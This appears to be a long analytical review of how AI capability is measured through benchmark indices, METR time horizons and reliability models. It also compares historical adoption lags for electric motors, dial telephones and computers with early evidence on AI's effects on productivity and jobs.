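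Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also tests for a general ability, by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half the variation, and its main weights were all positive and fairly even, as expected if a general ability underlies the scores.

The benchmarks agree partly because they compare models released years apart. Some cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, which almost any test would rank in the same order. The correlation is therefore better evidence that next year's models will beat this year's across the board than that today's best model is best at everything.

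The same analysis found a second, weaker pattern. Some models were good at agentic tasks, which take many steps on a computer, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The pattern was named "Claudiness" because the five models that showed it most strongly were all versions of Claude. It was only borderline significant, but it matched what people knew of Anthropic's priorities.

Epoch AI asks why a general factor exists at all. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs every task, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training data are better evidence, though such training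 might still generalise well.

Which explanation is right is probably the most important open question for aggregate forecasts. If the deep explanation is right, performance on untested tasks, including whichever one is the bottleneck, also improves as the index rises. Under the contingent explanation, performance on neglected tasks can stay poor despite a rising index, so a forecaster has to ask who is paying to improve it.

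The general factor may also be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the share of variation on four older benchmarks explained by a single factor fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024. But the later group had only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a change. Leading models were also close to full marks on some of these tests by then. Small differences between such high scores are partly noise, which lowers correlations even if models haven't become more specialised.

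More recent scores show modest specialisation. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. If those points are comparable with points on the main index, the six-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of progress. Forecasters can therefore use an index to estimate fairly closely when models reach a given score on familiar kinds of test, even if developers are choosing which abilities to build.

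### Measuring AI by the length of the task

METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. Skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

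$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\alpha}}$$

*t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. This is the same curve as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI runs, since agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed.

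METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough.

METR added much longer tasks in an update on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

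Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold per year. *METR Time Horizons* had estimated the same pace early in 2026, up from about threefold per year before 2024, and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in little more than four months, so an error of that size would shift a forecast date by only about that long. It would matter more if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because that could bias the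 doubling time. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

A long horizon on these tasks doesn't carry over to every kind of work. In its November tests, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on code because a computer can check the answer, but nobody has an automatic check for a good research idea.

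### What a 50% success rate leaves out

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for converting the 50% horizon into a horizon at higher success rates. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. If that failure rate is λ, the chance of getting through *t* minutes is

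$$P(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

By definition *P*(*h*) = ½, so λ = ln 2/*h*, and the formula becomes

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The success rate halves with each additional horizon length, from 50% at one horizon to 25% at two and 12.5% at three. This is Kremer's O-ring model with each minute as a task. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, each minute has a quality, or chance of success, of about 99.97%, and multiplying that over 2,400 minutes gives 50%.

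Solving for the longest task at a chosen success rate *s* gives

$$t_s = h \times \log_2(1/s)$$

For *s* = 0.99, the logarithm is 0.0145, or about 1/69. The table applies the formula to a 40-hour horizon and gives the time each success rate would take to reach 40-hour tasks, at both the current doubling time and METR's earlier estimate of seven months.

| Success rate | Horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Longest task now | Doublings to reach 40 hours | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
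|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 13 hours | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 6 hours | 2.7 | 10 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 35 minutes | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 | 34 months | 66 months |

If the model is right, unreliability delays the use of AI by a predictable amount. If the pace of progress holds, a firm that needs 99% success on week-long tasks would wait a little under two years longer than one that accepts 50%. A forecaster who extrapolates aggregate capability can therefore accept that reliability is a bottleneck and still predict when AI will transform a domain.

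The constant failure rate is only an approximation, and METR's data contradict its simplest version, in which every minute of every task carries the same risk of failure. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Under the simplest version, it would succeed on all six of six attempts for only one in 64 tasks of exactly the horizon length. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI.

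Such differences make the average success rate fall faster at first than the simple model predicts, so the 99% horizon should be even shorter than 1/69 of the 50% horizon. With the type of curve METR uses, if the 80% horizon were a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon would be about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, and the wait in the table would rise from 22 months to 28. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But it expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other.

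A firm that can identify the third of tasks that AI does reliably can hand those over now, without waiting for average performance to improve.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A constant failure rate per minute would make AI far more likely to fail a 30-minute task than a 2-minute one. Fithian's result suggests that once a model is 99% reliable on very short tasks, it may soon be nearly as reliable on half-hour ones, but reaching that reliability on longer tasks could take more time than the table implies.

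### From a score to a date

The time needed to reach a target horizon is *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*), where *h* is the current horizon, *H* is the target and *d* is the doubling time. Going from a working week of 40 hours to a working month of 167 takes 2.1 doublings, or about seven months at the current pace. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from the same starting point takes 20 months. On the ECI, a forecaster divides the remaining points by the points gained each year.

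Choosing the target is difficult. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, observes that METR and others often treat one month as the important level, while the AI Futures forecasting group has extended the 80% horizon to between 3 and 125 years. On current trends and the constant-failure model, AI would reach the one-month target in mid-2027 and the 125-year target in early 2031. The second target is about 1,500 times longer, but AI would reach it less than four years after the first. Because exponential growth is so fast, the choice of target has little effect on the date. This is reassuring only if the growth continues and if reaching some target on this scale would transform the domain.

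METR gives reasons to doubt that an 8-hour horizon would automate jobs. Its experts were new to each task, whereas an employee knows the firm and its code. The tasks also have clear, checkable goals, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

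Compute-based models replace the single target with a gradual curve. GATE, the Epoch AI growth model whose results appeared in the previous section, works as a loop:

1. Investors spend part of the economy's output on chips and on research into better chips and algorithms.
2. The amount of computing, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, gives effective compute.
3. The effective compute used to train AI determines what share of tasks it can do.
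4. AI does those tasks, using chips that also have to be paid for, and people do the rest. The model combines the tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1.
5. Higher output pays for the next round of investment.

Bottlenecks enter at several points in this loop. In step 4, the tasks that still need people limit output, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. Chip shortages limit how much work AI can do even when it has the ability. In step 1, research gets harder and chip factories take time to build. The core loop has no term for delays caused by medical licensing or by a department's refusal to reorganise. A forecaster who thinks these delays matter has to add them separately.

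Step 3 is also largely guesswork, because nobody has observed how much computing it takes to automate the whole economy. One approach is to estimate it from the human brain, as Erdil (2025) does briefly in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train a human-level mind with a good enough algorithm. Leading AI systems passed that amount around 2023. They also have enough data for most tasks, but still lack a good enough algorithm.

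Physical limits suggest that evolution used far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations to find the brain's algorithm. Erdil estimated that AI development had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations so far, and assumed that each tenfold increase from there to 10⁴⁵ was equally likely to be the one that produces human-level AI. He expected the total to grow a thousandfold, or three tenfold increases, by 2030. That gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by then if the starting point is 10³⁰ (three of fifteen increases), or 16% if it is 10²⁶ (three of nineteen). Halving the result to allow for errors in the model gave 10%. Erdil thought the true probability was significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

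If computing kept growing at that pace, the undiscounted chance would reach one half around 2039. This date depends heavily on the upper limit. Lowering it from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰ raises the chance by 2030 from 20% to 30%. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that, on information available in early 2025, the ability could plausibly arrive before 2030. It doesn't estimate when the ability would affect the economy.

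### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Erdil mainly wanted to criticise forecasts based on what AI is already used for. He thinks extrapolating trends works well for tasks that AI can do at least passably, but fails for tasks it cannot do at all. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, in an influential 2013 economics paper, expected computers to do best at problems that programmers could specify in advance. Deep learning then produced systems that did many tasks whose steps nobody had written down. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, the abilities that seemed most important nine years later.

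Erdil's recent example is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. The estimate starts from the finding that language models could affect 20% of work, measured by wages. Perhaps 23% of that would be worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of the economy's work. AI would save 30% of labour costs on those tasks, and labour is about half their total cost, so costs fall by 15% and productivity rises by about 18%. Multiplying 4.6% by 18% gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for slightly better versions of the language models of the time, but he objects that most of the gains will come from tasks outside the original 20%.

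Erdil's view also implied that AI would automate work in an unusual order. People are very good at seeing and moving because evolution refined these abilities over hundreds of millions of years, but human abstract reasoning is recent and probably inefficient. He therefore expected science to be more exposed to AI than studies of language models had suggested. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 fit that prediction well. They don't refute Acemoglu's estimate, which concerns output over a decade.

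Erdil's argument is also a reason for caution about capability indices. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, the ECI's curve can show only that the benchmark is very hard, not whether models will solve it next year or in twenty years. The tasks with no useful score may be the ones that hold back a domain, so a forecaster who relies on the index can be both too cautious about new abilities and too optimistic about the economy.

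### Averaging ten abilities

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measured ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, vision and several kinds of memory, and weighted them equally in the average. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%.

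Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the score with the generalized mean. Under the geometric mean, GPT-5 fell from 58% to 16% because it scored zero on one ability, long-term memory storage.

The 16% depends as much on the floor chosen for a zero score as on GPT-5's other nine scores. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with one millionth of full marks. A floor of 1% would have given GPT-5 about 40%, and a floor of one billionth about 8%.

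Fourati also simulated GPT-5 with its memory storage score raised to 30% and its other scores unchanged. The plain average rises from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. GPT-5's scores make it look far from general intelligence, but they also imply that improving this one weakness would close most of the gap between the two measures. These figures describe models from 2023 and 2025, not the frontier in late 2026.

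### Scales without a natural unit

Lewis objects to any inference about the speed of progress from such charts. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as one from 20°C to 30°C, but nothing guarantees that ten points on a capability scale always represent the same improvement. A student who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but not 50% better.

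Epoch AI's equal intervals come from its choice of an S-shaped curve. Lewis notes that other curves fit about as well and would space the models differently. Time horizons have a real unit, minutes, but taking them literally leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so one small version change would count as a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

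The objection also applies to the apparent speed-up in AI progress. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024 and that growth in time horizons became 40% faster that October, and treated the two findings as consistent. Lewis suggests that both accelerations may be artifacts of the tests. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes that are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, and many measure the kind of reasoning that new models are good at. METR's longer tasks may also separate models more sharply than its very short ones. He admits that the case is far from conclusive, since the slopes could also be steeper if the measured abilities were correct.

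One commenter on Lewis's essay pointed out that temperature is less simple than it seems, because different thermometers disagree between the points where they are calibrated to match. Engineers manage by choosing the outcome they need, finding measurements that predict it, and continually checking the predictions. Another commenter argued that the ECI and time horizons show the same progress in different units, since linear growth in one matches exponential growth in the other. Lewis largely agrees with this, and he suggests arguing about specific risks with specific evidence.

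For forecasting dates, the engineering reply is mostly right. A forecaster needs only a scale on which past progress forms a straight line and a target on that scale. The steps don't have to represent equal gains in "true capability". METR compared several curves and found that an exponential fitted its data much better than linear growth in hours. That is a good reason to extrapolate the logarithm of the horizon, whatever the logarithm measures. But setting the target still requires separate evidence about the level at which hospitals or criminals change what they do.

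Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad alternative, because a dollar of revenue means something without further interpretation. But they are no safer to extrapolate. A commenter who liked the idea noted that if Anthropic's revenue continued on its current trend, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

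## Adoption and productivity, from electric motors to AI

American factories got more than half of their driving power from electric motors before their productivity growth picked up. Such delays are the main historical evidence for weakest-link forecasts, because the technology worked but something else held back the productivity gains. They also show how well economic statistics tracked earlier technologies, which matters when using the same statistics to judge AI.

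### Electric motors in the factory

Factories once drove all their machines from a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron or steel shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building.

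Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, but for years the motors replaced only the engine. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Later, under "group drive", each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Factories could eliminate shafts only with "unit drive", which put a motor on every machine.

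The table compares the spread of motors with productivity in manufacturing. Each motor share is the horsepower of electric motors, from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, divided by Devine's total for all power that drove machinery. The productivity figures come from Devine's indexes.

| Year | Electric motors' share of driving power | Growth in output per hour, previous ten years | Change in output per unit of capital, previous ten years |
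|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 1.4% a year | −10% |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% a year | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% a year | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% a year | +52% |

Growth in output per hour was slow and fell slightly over the twenty years to 1919, even as electric motors went from supplying a twentieth of the power used to drive machinery to more than half.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay partly to the price of power. Electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when regional utilities with large power stations cut their prices substantially in real terms. Factory buildings were the other obstacle, because an old plant full of shafts still worked and replacing it didn't pay until owners began investing heavily in new plants in the 1920s. They could then use unit drive, build on one storey with lighter walls,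 place machines in the order of the work, and change one department without shutting down the rest.

Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

Electricity and changes in the labor market both contributed to the growth in productivity. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped to raise industrial wages, relative to other prices, by 50 to 70% in a decade, and employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. David and Wright think electrification and these labor market changes reinforced each other. They also found that output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most, so motors probably account for a large share of the growth, though nobody knows exactly how large.

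### Ninety years to replace the switchboard

Telephone operators connected early calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the company converted its last manual exchange in 1978.

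Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, chose to study AT&T because the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply to it. AT&T had capital and skilled managers, and it made its own equipment. It also had a strong motive to automate. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so a city with 45,000 telephones has more than a billion possible connections. At the rate it was growing, AT&T would eventually have needed most of the young women in American cities as operators.

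Replacing operators was difficult because nearly every other part of the telephone business relied on them. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped in emergencies. Callers asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until someone thought of putting letters beside the numbers. Customers also had to learn to place their own calls. Automation replaced wages with capital costs, and regulators had to approve any resulting change in prices.

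Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show why a firm in this position may do nothing for years. Each activity, such as billing, involves its own task and one shared task, in this case switching. Automating either task saves money, and so does using the same kind of technology for both. Suppose an activity costs 100 before any savings, automating one task saves 10, and using the same kind of technology for both saves 15. The activity then costs 85 with both tasks manual, 90 with only switching automated, and 65 with both automated. Automating only switching therefore raises the firm's running costs, even though automating both tasks would cut them by almost a quarter.

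By 1917 AT&T had solved enough of these problems to recommend dial service in large cities. Cost then became the bottleneck. Mechanical switching paid off by managing the complexity of large exchanges, so it was worth little in a small town until the equipment improved or the town grew. Around 1940, congressional hearings raised the prospect of complete mechanisation "in a few years". Extrapolating linearly from the 1930 and 1940 figures would have put it in 1954, 24 years before it happened.

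Most of the cities that converted to dial telephones before 1940 switched everyone at once, and the number of operators in small and medium-sized cities fell by nearly half. National adoption rose slowly because cities switched at different times.

### Computers and the short boom

In 1990, about as much time had passed since the first microprocessors as had passed since the first power stations for factories in 1900. Only about one business in ten worldwide used computers in 1990. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

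American output per hour then grew by about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before slowing again (Frey, 2026, *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*). The usual explanation for the delay is that firms lacked the software, skills and procedures to use computers well. Shops began scanning barcodes in the 1970s, for example, but Feigenbaum and Gross point out that the full benefit also required stock-control systems, trained staff and suppliers who printed codes on their packaging. This bottleneck seems to have eased in the mid-1990s, though the date is less certain than those for factories and telephones because firms reorganised gradually and the internet arrived at the same time.

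The boom's short life fits the weak-link account. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of business income has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, while computing power rose sharply. A technology adds to productivity growth roughly its share of costs multiplied by its yearly improvement. Jones and Tonetti put TFP growth in the computer industry at 12.8% a year, which gives a contribution of about 0.55 percentage points a year at the 4.3% share and 0.38 at the 3.0% share. Better machines therefore explain only part of the boom, and the rest presumably came from what firms did with them.

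### Long lags and quick exceptions

Delays were longer still across the world. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag varied widely, and newer technologies spread faster. The lag also measures only the time until a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people or firms there use it heavily.

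Some technologies could be adopted with few other changes. American farmers adopted hybrid maize quickly once seed suited to their local conditions was on sale, because they could plant it much as they had planted the old kind. The lack of a suitable local variety had been the only obstacle. Vaccines and antibiotics also spread rapidly in the middle of the twentieth century without much change in how doctors worked.

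Feigenbaum and Gross use these cases to argue that the delay in adopting a new technology depends on how many other activities it disturbs. Forecasters can check this in advance, so it is more useful to them than an average delay. Software that flags suspicious card payments fits into a bank's existing process, much as new seed fitted into a farm. An AI that replaced the first point of contact in a hospital would affect records, billing, staffing and liability, much as the dial telephone affected many other activities at AT&T.

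### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti measured the contribution of automation to American growth since 1950, using the task model described earlier. In that model a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while the person hardly does. They write TFP growth as

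$$\text{TFP growth} = \text{baseline} + s_K \times (g_K - g_L)$$

Here *g_K* and *g_L* are the yearly improvements of machines and people at their tasks, and *s_K* is capital's share of income. The baseline includes people's improvement and anything else that raises productivity. For private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline is −0.1% a year, capital's share is 0.35, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. These figures give growth of about 1.2% a year, almost all of it from better machines.

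Those machines would have added little to productivity if firms had stopped automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider a scenario in which machines kept improving at the same pace but no new tasks were automated after 1950. They calculate that automated work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of standing at 42%, and that TFP growth would have been 87% lower.

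Among narrower industries, a freeze in 1987 would have removed 50% of later TFP growth in retail and software and 57% in car manufacturing, but only 20% in computers. All of these figures assume that inventors would have kept improving machines just as fast without new uses for them. Jones and Tonetti concede that this may not be true.

The weak point is the rate at which machines took over human tasks, which Jones and Tonetti estimated with ChatGPT. For private business it is 1.7% of the remaining human tasks per year. The baseline is the growth of labour-augmenting productivity, which is 2.3% a year, minus that rate divided by 1 − σ:

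$$2.3 - \frac{1.7}{0.7} \approx -0.1$$

If the true rate were half as high, the baseline would rise to 1.1%, which is nearly all of actual TFP growth. The advantage of machines over people would then shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In software publishing, machines would appear to have improved more slowly than people. In retail and computers, the advantage of machines would still be about 2 points a year.

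The share of growth lost after 1950 also depends on σ, ranging from 57% at σ = 0.1 to 134% at σ = 0.5. A loss above 100% would mean that productivity had fallen. The 87% figure is therefore best read as support for the general idea that growth came from giving machines more tasks, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The history of factory motors supports the same idea and does not rely on ChatGPT. Productivity grew slowly while motors turned the old shafts, and grew quickly once owners could use them to rearrange the whole process.

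### Wide use of AI, shallow use in firms

Four years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues reported that consumers and firms were rapidly increasing their use of AI, but that most firms still used it lightly or not at all. Economists similarly described AI use as "wide but shallow" to the Federal Reserve's Kevin Warsh in November 2026, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

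A person can start using a chatbot in a minute without asking anyone, so individual adoption resembles the spread of hybrid seed. Deep use in a company is closer to the telephone exchange. A survey that counts any use combines the two. By that measure, the Taftville mill would have counted as fully electrified while its motors were still turning the old shafts.

Revenue is a better guide to depth of adoption, because firms rarely keep paying for something they don't use. Carollo and colleagues found that AI model developers had grown extremely fast and made up a noticeable share of the software industry's output. But software is only about 2% of American GDP, so even a large share of it is small relative to the whole economy.

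Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year, a continuous growth rate of about 110%. By the rule used above for computers, AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it accounted for 0.1% of business costs and firms turned every efficiency gain into useful work. At 1% of costs, it would add 1.1 points. Efficiency on benchmarks probably overstates the gain in useful work, and AI's share of costs would fall as it got cheaper unless firms kept finding new tasks for it. At this level of spending, we should therefore expect small effects on national productivity, however capable the models are.

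Revenue can also mislead. It leaves out the value of free services, and it can fall when competition cuts prices, even if people use AI more. Some of it comes from start-ups spending investors' money. Computers' falling share of income suggests that AI companies' share of the economy could peak long before AI's effects do.

### Productivity figures and the J-curve

Most of the recent pickup in American productivity growth seems to predate generative AI, as the opening section reported. Ordinary software may be one cause of the pickup. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) cite their own estimate that producing and using software accounted for about half of American labour productivity growth and of its acceleration since 2017.

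Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively in good times. On that measure, labour productivity grew only 0.2% over 2025. Company managers are more positive. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that they increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though the effect isn't clear in national data. Managers also have a reason to tell investors that their AI spending is paying off.

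The productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues described in 2021, is one way to explain why productivity statistics can be weak despite real progress. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The firm then assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures around AI, and output falls to 90. The new procedures may last for years, as a machine would, but national accounts treat much of this work as a running cost rather than an investment. Measured productivity therefore drops by 10%. If all 100 workers later produce 115 units, measured productivity jumps, but the statistics don't attribute any of the gain to the earlier investment. Plotted over time, the dip and the rise look like a J.

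The J-curve can't explain slow growth indefinitely. If the firm kept ten people on redesign every year, its measured output would stay 10% too low, but its growth rate would be normal. To lower measured growth by one point a year for three years, the whole economy would have to move another 1% of its work into unmeasured reorganisation each year. Most of the companies whose executives spoke to Peck had bought AI tools without working out what to do next, which suggests that many had barely started reorganising. If so, reorganisation is lowering measured growth only a little at present, and most of the J-curve's dip may still be to come.

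Bontadini and colleagues look for AI in the accounts more directly, through the price of AI services and the share of income that AI capital earns. Taken alone, falling prices suggest that AI will be used extensively in the coming years. But their estimates of how firms respond to prices are less encouraging, and are consistent with an economy that has weak links and invests too little in organisation. They also warn that firms mostly rent AI through cloud subscriptions, which accountants record as everyday purchases, so some of the AI capital that a bank or factory uses is counted in the software industry.

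### White-collar jobs

Carollo and colleagues found AI's effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed. They saw signs of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and expected most of the change to come later. The economists who spoke to Warsh warned that white-collar workers might face a "China shock", like the lasting job losses in American manufacturing towns that competed with Chinese imports.

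Weak hiring of young office workers has other explanations. Technology companies recruited heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and higher interest rates after 2022 made expansion more expensive. Some employers may also be delaying hiring because of what they expect AI to do, which would make AI a cause of the weakness even if it had not yet replaced anyone.

Telling these apart is harder than it was for telephones. Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that switched to dial with similar cities that had not yet switched. ChatGPT became available across the country on one day, so researchers have to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Programming and other office jobs at technology firms are among the most exposed, and were also among the most affected by interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom.

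In a separate study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that dial switching eliminated most telephone operator jobs without reducing overall employment among later cohorts of young women, who found clerical and service work instead. But women who were already operators when dial switching arrived were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work a decade later. The national employment rate could therefore have stayed the same even though the people who lost their jobs suffered lasting harm.

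### What the statistics can detect

Suppose productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year around its trend. The error in average growth over *n* years is then about 1/√*n* points. If a change has to be twice that error to be detected, a half-point rise in the trend takes 16 years to detect and a one-point rise takes four. A three-point rise would be detectable within a year.

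The 2026 figures are therefore good evidence that AI was not yet adding several percentage points a year to American growth. They are weak evidence on whether it was adding half a point, and weaker still on what will happen in the 2030s. The surge in factory productivity in the 1920s could not have been predicted from the 1919 figures. But that example doesn't justify confidence that AI will bring a similar surge. Historians study the electric motor because it eventually transformed manufacturing, and many inventions with equally poor early figures had little effect.

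Frey expects AI to do worse than computers because checking its work is a new bottleneck. Unlike a spreadsheet doing arithmetic, AI can make errors that look plausible, so someone with expertise has to review its output. In 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing citations that AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers found the errors. Frey thinks checking will often take up most of the time saved on drafting.

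He may be right about law, where a person has to be responsible for a filing. But his comparison is too favorable to computers, which took decades to raise productivity even without this problem. AI can also do some of the checking. As described in the opening section, the community behind Lean, the proof-checking language, declared full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the next day. Programmers can also have AI write tests as well as code.

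The main reason to doubt that AI will repeat the old delays is that it can do some of the work of adopting it. AI can write the software that connects it to a company's old databases, draft new procedures and train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory and a telephone switch could not rewrite AT&T's billing system. Bontadini and colleagues treat coordination, meaning assigning, monitoring and adjusting other tasks, as a task itself, and they see AI becoming able to do more of it.

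AI still cannot remove some barriers to its own adoption, such as medical licensing rules and managers' unwillingness to give up their departments. Computers are a partial precedent for a technology that helps supply what its adoption requires, since programmers used them to write the software firms lacked. Even so, about 25 years passed between the first microprocessors and the productivity boom.

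## Controlled experiments on tasks and on finished work

National statistics mix AI's effect with everything else that changes in a year. Experiments avoid much of this problem because researchers can decide who may use AI or have people and AI do the same work. Their results still vary widely. AI looks close to expert level on single, clearly specified tasks, but far from it when a client or colleague has to accept the finished work.

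### One task at a time

In an early trial, programmers wrote a small JavaScript web server as quickly as they could. Those who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a person types, took about 56% less time than those who didn't, according to *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). The goal was clear, and the server didn't have to fit into an existing product.

OpenAI later built a much broader test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Its tasks came from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. By October 2025 the best models' finished work was approaching the experts' in quality, and performance had been improving at a roughly steady rate. Models also did better when the task came with more context, which employees usually have to find for themselves.

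### Experienced developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that used work the participants needed to do anyway. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They chose 246 tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It made them 19% slower, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

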